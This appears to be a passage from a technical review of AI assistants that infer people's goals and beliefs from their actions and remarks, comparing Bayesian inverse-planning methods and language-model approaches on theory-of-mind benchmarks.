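*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a more recent assistant that infers goals from actions. It also operates in a grid with locked doors and colored keys, this time with 9 to 25 rooms and two to six possible goals. The person is simulated, and the assistant can walk through walls.

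The helper infers which subtask the person is working on, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door, and which goal that subtask serves. For a subtask c, it compares the cost of the person's route so far with the lowest possible cost. If the difference is Δd, the likelihood is:

P(behavior | c) ∝ exp(−Δd)

This is the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, applied to a whole route. The helper finds the probability of a goal by combining the probabilities of the subtasks with how well each subtask fits that goal. It then does whichever subtask would save the person the most steps on average over the goals.

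The helper finds possible subtasks automatically by looking for things in the environment that can change, such as whether a door is locked. This removes one of the components that CLIPS's designers wrote by hand, but Shen and colleagues still provide the candidate goals and a map of how the rooms, keys and doors are connected.

In 500 test problems, the person needed an average of 40 steps alone. The table shows how many steps different helpers saved:

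| Helper | Average steps saved |
|---|---|
| Opens the nearest door with the nearest key | 4.1 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 |
| Commits to a goal once it seems likely enough | 12.0 |
| Keeps updating its probabilities | 13.7 |

Most of the benefit came from choosing subtasks that were useful for several goals. Inferring the goal saved another 3.6 steps, but this saving shrank when the person behaved erratically. When half of the person's actions were random, they needed 144 steps alone, 78 with a helper that treated all goals as equally likely, and 76 with the full helper.

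Shen and colleagues report similar running times for all the helpers, but they tested at most six goals, too few to show much about how running time grows with the number of goals. Computation may not be their only reason for staying with a grid, because a grid also makes it easy to measure exactly how many steps a helper saves.

### The planned web assistant

In *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Tan proposes WebAssistant, which would extend CLIPS to the open web by following instructions in a browser. Websites would be easier to perceive than a real kitchen, because a program can read much of a page's content directly instead of recognizing objects through a camera. But people use the web for far more purposes than a designer could list, and every site works differently.

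The plan therefore begins with the Web Agent Planning Language, a notation for describing what can happen on a website in enough detail for planning and inverse planning. It would describe websites as PDDL describes the grid and the simulated home. At first, someone would presumably have to write these descriptions by hand, since Tan doesn't schedule automatic modeling of websites until the third year.

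A first version of the language is due in the first year, and a browser extension with an accompanying paper is due in the second. Zhi-Xuan's position at the National University of Singapore began in August 2025. If the schedule started then, the extension and paper are due by August 2027.

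## Attempts to carry the method into larger environments

CLIPS required its designers to supply a planner, a list of goals and a symbolic description of the rules for each environment. Other researchers have used a language model for one or more of these jobs, or have trained a network to infer the goal directly. Much of this work comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, so many of its tests cover beliefs as well as goals. Most of the systems use only a person's actions, and few combine them with what the person says.

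### Scoring actions and remarks without a planner

CLIPS uses a planner to estimate how probable an action is under each goal. A language model can estimate this directly from its general knowledge of how people behave. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to homes where people both act and talk, using a method called LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning). Like CLIPS, LIMP multiplies the likelihood of a person's actions by the likelihood of their remarks.

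The MuMA-ToM benchmark contains 225 interactions between two simulated people in VirtualHome, the simulator that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used to test CLIPS. A video shows part of each interaction, and a text describes the rest. The benchmark has 900 questions, each with three options, about where one person thinks an object is, whether that person wants to help or hinder the other, or what that person thinks the other wants.

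In one interaction, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Jessica may have been mistaken or lying. The question therefore includes the assumption that she knows what is in the cabinet, which makes lying the better explanation. Questions of this kind always include assumptions about the other unknowns, so LIMP never has to infer everything about a person at once.

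LIMP starts by turning the video into a list of actions and remarks. GPT-4o then combines this list with the text and fills in gaps. If the video model reports only that someone "grabs some object", for example, the text may show that the object was juice. This step raised the accuracy of the listed actions from 54% to 87%. GPT-4o also turns each answer option into a hypothesis H about what the person believes and wants. LIMP then compares the hypotheses:

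P(H | a, u) ∝ P(H) × Π P(aₜ | past, H) × Π P(uₜ | past, H)

aₜ and uₜ are the person's action and remark at step t, and "past" is everything that both people did and said before that step. Π denotes the product of the terms over all steps. GPT-4o supplies each likelihood.

In another example, someone puts a potato in the fridge and later walks toward a table. Both a helpful and an unhelpful person might do this. But if the person says, "I found a potato inside fridge," they are revealing its true location, which someone trying to hinder the other would be unlikely to do. If, for illustration, the remark has a likelihood of 0.4 under helping and 0.02 under hindering, it favors helping by 20 to 1. Unlike CLIPS, LIMP can represent a lie, because it treats a false remark as likely from an unhelpful person.

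LIMP scores each action given the person's earlier remarks, so it also doesn't have to assume that words and actions are independent once the plan is known. If someone says "I'll check the fridge" and then walks to it, the walk should add little evidence. However, the benchmark scores don't show whether GPT-4o makes this adjustment.

The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. Guessing would score 33%.

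| | Beliefs about objects | Helping or hindering | Beliefs about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |

The earlier method BIP-ALM also combines a language model with inverse planning, but it considers only one person's goals and beliefs. Without inverse planning, LIMP's score fell to 55.3%, so better perception cannot explain most of its lead over GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues suggest that it is much easier for a language model to produce a lie for someone who wants to mislead than to recognize one. The same asymmetry is the usual reason for using Bayes' rule.

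The scores are good evidence for combining Bayes' rule with a language model, but weaker evidence for combining words with actions, because they don't show how much the words and the actions each contributed. The program that generated the interactions also used language models, so its remarks may be easier for GPT-4o to score than remarks by real people.

### Steering a large model with a small one

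A language model may know a lot about homes in general but little about how people behave in a particular one. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, address this with a small model trained on 1,000 simulated household videos. Training a very large model in the same way would be expensive, so they measure how training changed the small model and apply the same change to the large one:

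P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

Here P_trained and P_untrained are the small model's probabilities for action a after and before training. All three models also receive the state, the goal and the person's beliefs.

Suppose James wants wine and thinks it is in the cabinet. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| James's next move | Large model | Small model before training | Small model after training | Result |
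|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the cabinet | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| To the fridge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| To the sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Training doubled the small model's probability for the cabinet, so the formula doubles the large model's probability too, before rescaling.

The test was MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 questions about 134 videos of a simulated person searching a home. The person doesn't speak, so the method uses only actions. Because each question has two options, the method compares at most two goals at a time.

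| Source of the likelihoods | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, untrained | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, untrained | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained | 75.7% |
| BIP-ALM with a trained Llama 2 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, steered by the trained small model | 81.3% |
| People | 93.0% |

Training on the right kind of behavior helped more than making the model fifty times larger. On one of the four types of goal question, the untrained large model was right 21% of the time, while guessing would score 50%, so its likelihoods systematically favored the wrong goal. Watching for longer would not correct this, because each further action could add more misleading evidence. Steering raised the score on these questions to 76.5%.

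The small model was trained only on apartments, but the steered model still scored about 80% in five other settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. This suggests that some of what the small model learned about searching applies beyond apartments.

### Proposing the possible goals

LIMP and the steered model take their hypotheses from the answer options. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) names reliance on multiple-choice tests as a key limitation of LIMP and BIP-ALM. A robot in a real home would have no answer options, so it would have to come up with the possible goals itself.

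In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used GPT-4o to list hypotheses about a person's preferences. They applied their method, LAIP, to someone walking through a series of rooms to choose between a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. The person says nothing and can't see at first whether the Mexican and Japanese restaurants are open. GPT-4o produced 20 hypotheses, such as that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

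In one scenario, the person walks until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. This fits the hypothesis that they prefer Japanese food and settle for Chinese. LAIP has GPT-4o estimate how likely each move would be given each hypothesis and what the person could see at the time, then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses with Bayes' rule.

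| Method, all using GPT-4o | Probability of the right preference |
|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning in a single reply | 11.9% |
| Direct answer | 1.2% |

All 20 hypotheses started at 5%, so GPT-4o's direct answer gave the right one a lower probability than it had before the person moved. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, which was what they finally ate. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP correctly lowered the probability of the same hypothesis to 0.3%.

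All the methods received the same list of hypotheses, so the comparison shows the value of Bayes' rule once that list exists, but not whether GPT-4o would propose the right hypothesis in a less familiar situation. The test was also small, with two scenarios and ten runs of each.

A list in ordinary language can also contain overlapping hypotheses. If two of the 20 entries are different ways of saying that the person likes Chinese food best, that idea starts at 10% probability while the others start at 5%. The correction that open-ended SIPS makes for easily guessed words would be hard to apply to GPT-4o's list, because one goal can have many phrasings and their total probability is unknown.

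The word-guessing experiment that Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues ran with open-ended SIPS is still one of the clearest tests of whether a method generates the right goal at all, because it provided no answer options. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot, which proposes dishes based on both a person's words and actions, is closer to what a household assistant would need.

### Choosing what to model

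Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, have a language model choose what to include in the Bayesian model, as well as propose hypotheses. AutoToM starts with the latest step and as few unobserved variables as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it tries adding variables, such as the person's goal or beliefs, or going back to earlier steps. It measures how useful a model M is by:

U = −H − α|M|

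H is the entropy of the answer, so U rises as the answer becomes more certain. |M| is the number of unobserved variables, and α is a penalty for each one, which keeps the model small.

In one story, a florist named Kavya wants to make a beautiful bouquet. A monkey damages some roses, and Kavya then starts arranging them. The question is whether Kavya thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses and what Kavya might have seen and believed, but not what Kavya did. It gives each answer a probability of 50%, for an entropy of 0.693. With a penalty of 0.04, U is −0.733, just below the minimum of −0.693.

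AutoToM therefore adds Kavya's action and goal. Someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses, so Kavya probably thinks they are fresh.

This rule favors models that are certain, whether or not their answers are correct. In the example, the first model would have passed if it had assigned a probability of about 64% to either answer, even the wrong one. AutoToM would then have stopped before considering what Kavya did.

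AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. It scored 82.7% when people chose the variables for it, so automating this choice lowered the score by only 1.8 percentage points. On MuMA-ToM, where it used both remarks and actions, it scored 81.4%, about 5 percentage points more than LIMP.

AutoToM still sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses or left out an important variable. It also estimated likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses were similar. That could be a serious weakness in a kitchen, where someone making a salad and someone making a sandwich may do much the same things at first. In the household benchmarks, the answer options still included the right answer, so AutoToM was guaranteed to consider it.

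### Writing a symbolic model for each situation

LIRAS, the system that Ying and colleagues compared with OpenAI's o3 in the two-player mazes, keeps the planner and has a language model write its inputs. Given a description of the situation, the language model writes the rules in PDDL, the notation CLIPS uses. It also specifies what the person might want, what they can see and how much effort their actions might take. A vision model then reads each image one grid square at a time, and an extended version of SIPS infers the goal.

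Suppose a red gem is behind a red door and a blue gem is behind a blue door. A person walks toward a red key, and going toward the less useful key first would add 4 to the total cost. Under the usual rules, with a β of 1, this favors the red gem by about 55 to 1. In one of Ying and colleagues' variants, a key opens only doors of a different color. The language model has to change one condition in the rules, so that the colors of the key and door must differ instead of match. The planner then finds that the red key opens the blue door, and the same walk favors the blue gem by the same ratio.

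The variants reuse images from the basic mazes, so a system can notice the change only by reading the description. Ying and colleagues also tested LIRAS on 78 scenes of a student choosing a food truck and 47 scenes of an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain. They used the same general prompt throughout, with one worked example, which is an advantage over CLIPS.

In LIRAS, the language describes the situation and doesn't come from the person in it, so LIRAS doesn't test how to combine a person's own requests with their actions. An extension could treat requests as CLIPS does, but a person or another language model would have to specify which parts of a plan people mention.

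LIRAS also keeps generating rules until it has a program that runs, but that program can still contain wrong rules. If the language model left out the rule that keys disappear after use, the planner would let one key open two doors, and the inference would rely on that mistake. Ying and colleagues found that the programs that ran varied little in meaning, probably because the instructions for a maze leave little unclear, but people in a kitchen follow many unwritten rules.

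Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, test a similar idea in situations where it is less obvious which factors matter. Their language model reads a story about a sports event, such as a canoe race, recalls relevant background knowledge and writes a small program that relates the athletes' strength, effort and results. In the hardest experiment, the stories included new details that other participants had made up to change people's predictions. The programs matched people's judgments better than the language model did on its own. This suggests that a language model can add factors a designer never thought of, although the study isn't about inferring goals from actions.

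### Training a network in advance

Another option is to do most of the computation before the assistant interacts with the person. The FISER network takes this approach using both words and actions, while AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, learns to help from a person's building actions, without spoken requests.

A planner can also be used to train a network. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes MindZero, a method that rewards a network according to a planner's estimates of how likely the observed actions are. The network learns to infer what the person is thinking in a single pass, without training examples labeled with the right answer.

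The drawback is that a trained network mixes its prior with its evidence. Suppose it learned from homes where people wanted soup 80% of the time and salad the other 20%. After watching someone cook, it gives soup a probability of 0.9. The odds have risen only from 4:1 to 9:1, so the actions favor soup by 2.25:1. In a home where people want soup only 20% of the time, the same actions should give soup a probability of 0.36. In a Bayesian system, a designer can change the prior directly. A designer can adjust a network's output to match a new prior only if its probabilities are accurate and the designer knows how common each goal was in training.

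### Whether language-model scores are likelihoods

Unlike a likelihood, a language model's score may not take into account what else the person could have done. Liao and colleagues' method, PIP-ToM, gets its scores from the probability of one of two possible replies to a question.

Someone who opens the fridge may want milk, which is only in the fridge, or a snack, which is equally likely to be in the fridge, the cupboard or a drawer. A person who wants milk would nearly always open the fridge first, but a person who wants a snack would do so about one time in three. Opening the fridge first therefore favors milk by about 3 to 1. But a language model asked only whether opening the fridge is likely might answer "yes" with a probability of 0.9 in both cases, which would provide no evidence for either goal.

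The full version of LAIP avoids this problem by scoring every possible move and rescaling the scores so they add up to 1. This works when there are only a few rooms to walk to, but a person in a kitchen could do hundreds of things next.

PIP-ToM also adjusts its scores according to what each person could have known. It multiplies a score by a number above 1 if an event supports the hypothesis, and by a number below 1 if the event contradicts it. Liao and colleagues state that the results are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, so answers with a probability of 70% may not be right about 70% of the time.

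They also tested weaker and stronger adjustments by raising these numbers to the power of 0.75 or 1.25, much like changing an evidence weight. With GPT-5.4, PIP-ToM scored 93.1% on MuMA-ToM with the weaker adjustments, 94.6% with the standard ones and 95.2% with the stronger ones. But this stability is little evidence of calibration, because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option ranks first. A probability of 0.4 can earn the same credit as one of 0.99, though an assistant would need to distinguish them when deciding whether to act or ask a question.

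*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* has language models state a probability for every goal, using only a person's actions. The problems had about 14 possible goals on average. The table shows how often the true goal received the highest probability or was tied for it:

| | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
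| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

The landmark method is a symbolic program that identifies the actions required for each goal and counts how many the person has taken. Given a tenth of the actions, it scores 39% and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scores 28% when the credit for each answer is divided by the number of goals tied for the top score. Without this division, GPT-OSS-20B seems to do better with little evidence, because it typically gave several goals the same top score.

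GPT-4o did no better after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them, whereas an observer with accurate likelihoods should improve. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. All the models tended to be overconfident after seeing few actions. The order in which the goals were listed also affected their answers, which should not happen under Bayes' rule.

The results for GPT-5.4 probably understate what it can do. The prompt required the probabilities before any explanation, and GPT-5.4 wrote only about 1,200 tokens per problem. GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 7,000 to 11,000, most of which must have been reasoning. The smaller model's lead therefore suggests that combining evidence from many actions takes many intermediate steps, which a language model can work through in its reasoning if allowed to, and which Bayes' rule makes explicit, one action at a time.

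### How much Bayes' rule adds to stronger models

Liao and colleagues compare GPT-4o and the much stronger GPT-5.4, each with and without PIP-ToM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Only MuMA-ToM includes the person's own remarks.

| | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 81.4 | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o with PIP-ToM | 92.6 | 99.7 | 90.3 |
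| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 94.6 | 99.7 | 91.3 |
| People | 93.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 |

On MuMA-ToM, PIP-ToM's advantage over the language model alone shrank from 29 percentage points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 alone also did better than AutoToM with GPT-4o. A stronger model can therefore do much of what the explicit method does when it has both remarks and actions to interpret. But the goal questions in MMToM-QA require inferring what someone is looking for when the only evidence is a long, silent search. GPT-5.4 alone did no better than guessing on these questions, and PIP-ToM still raised its score by 42 points.

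It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from Bayes' rule. PIP-ToM also keeps a record of what each person has seen and heard, and uses rules to decide which events are relevant to each question. When Liao and colleagues removed the relevance rules, PIP-ToM with GPT-4o scored 80.3% on MuMA-ToM, about the same as AutoToM. They don't report AutoToM's score with GPT-5.4, which would have been a more direct test. PDDL-Mind, which keeps a symbolic record of events but doesn't use Bayesian inference, scored 88.0% on MuMA-ToM and 85.7% on the MMToM-QA goal questions with GPT-4o. It worked from text alone, so the comparison is not exact, but an accurate record of events may explain much of the improvement.

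Bayesian inference with AutoToM can lower a weak model's accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 48.3% on MuMA-ToM alone and 37.8% with AutoToM. InternVL3.5-8B, another small model, fell from 47.8% to 30.1%, slightly below chance. Both models improved on MMToM-QA, so the effect depends on the task. If a model estimates likelihoods poorly, multiplying them can produce a worse answer than asking the model directly.

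A system can also err by assuming that people know everything it knows. Suppose someone leaves a mug on the table and, while they are away, another person moves it to the cupboard. If the first person comes back and walks to the table, they probably want the mug. A system that assumes they know about the move would conclude that they want something else.

Liao and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning with 50 stories in which a person either saw or did not see an object move to one of two places. GPT-4o answered 57% of the questions about the person's belief correctly, AutoToM 57.5%, and PIP-ToM 98.5%. Without its record of what each person had seen, PIP-ToM was right only 22% of the time when the move was hidden, and every wrong answer gave the object's real location. The questions were about beliefs rather than goals, but a method that gets a person's belief wrong will also misinterpret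 their search for the object.

PIP-ToM takes a lot of computation. With GPT-5.4, it used an average of 17,000 tokens per question on MuMA-ToM and 6,400 on MMToM-QA. For each question, the system can examine the whole episode before answering. An assistant that helps someone while they work would have to repeat much of this analysis as new actions and remarks come in.
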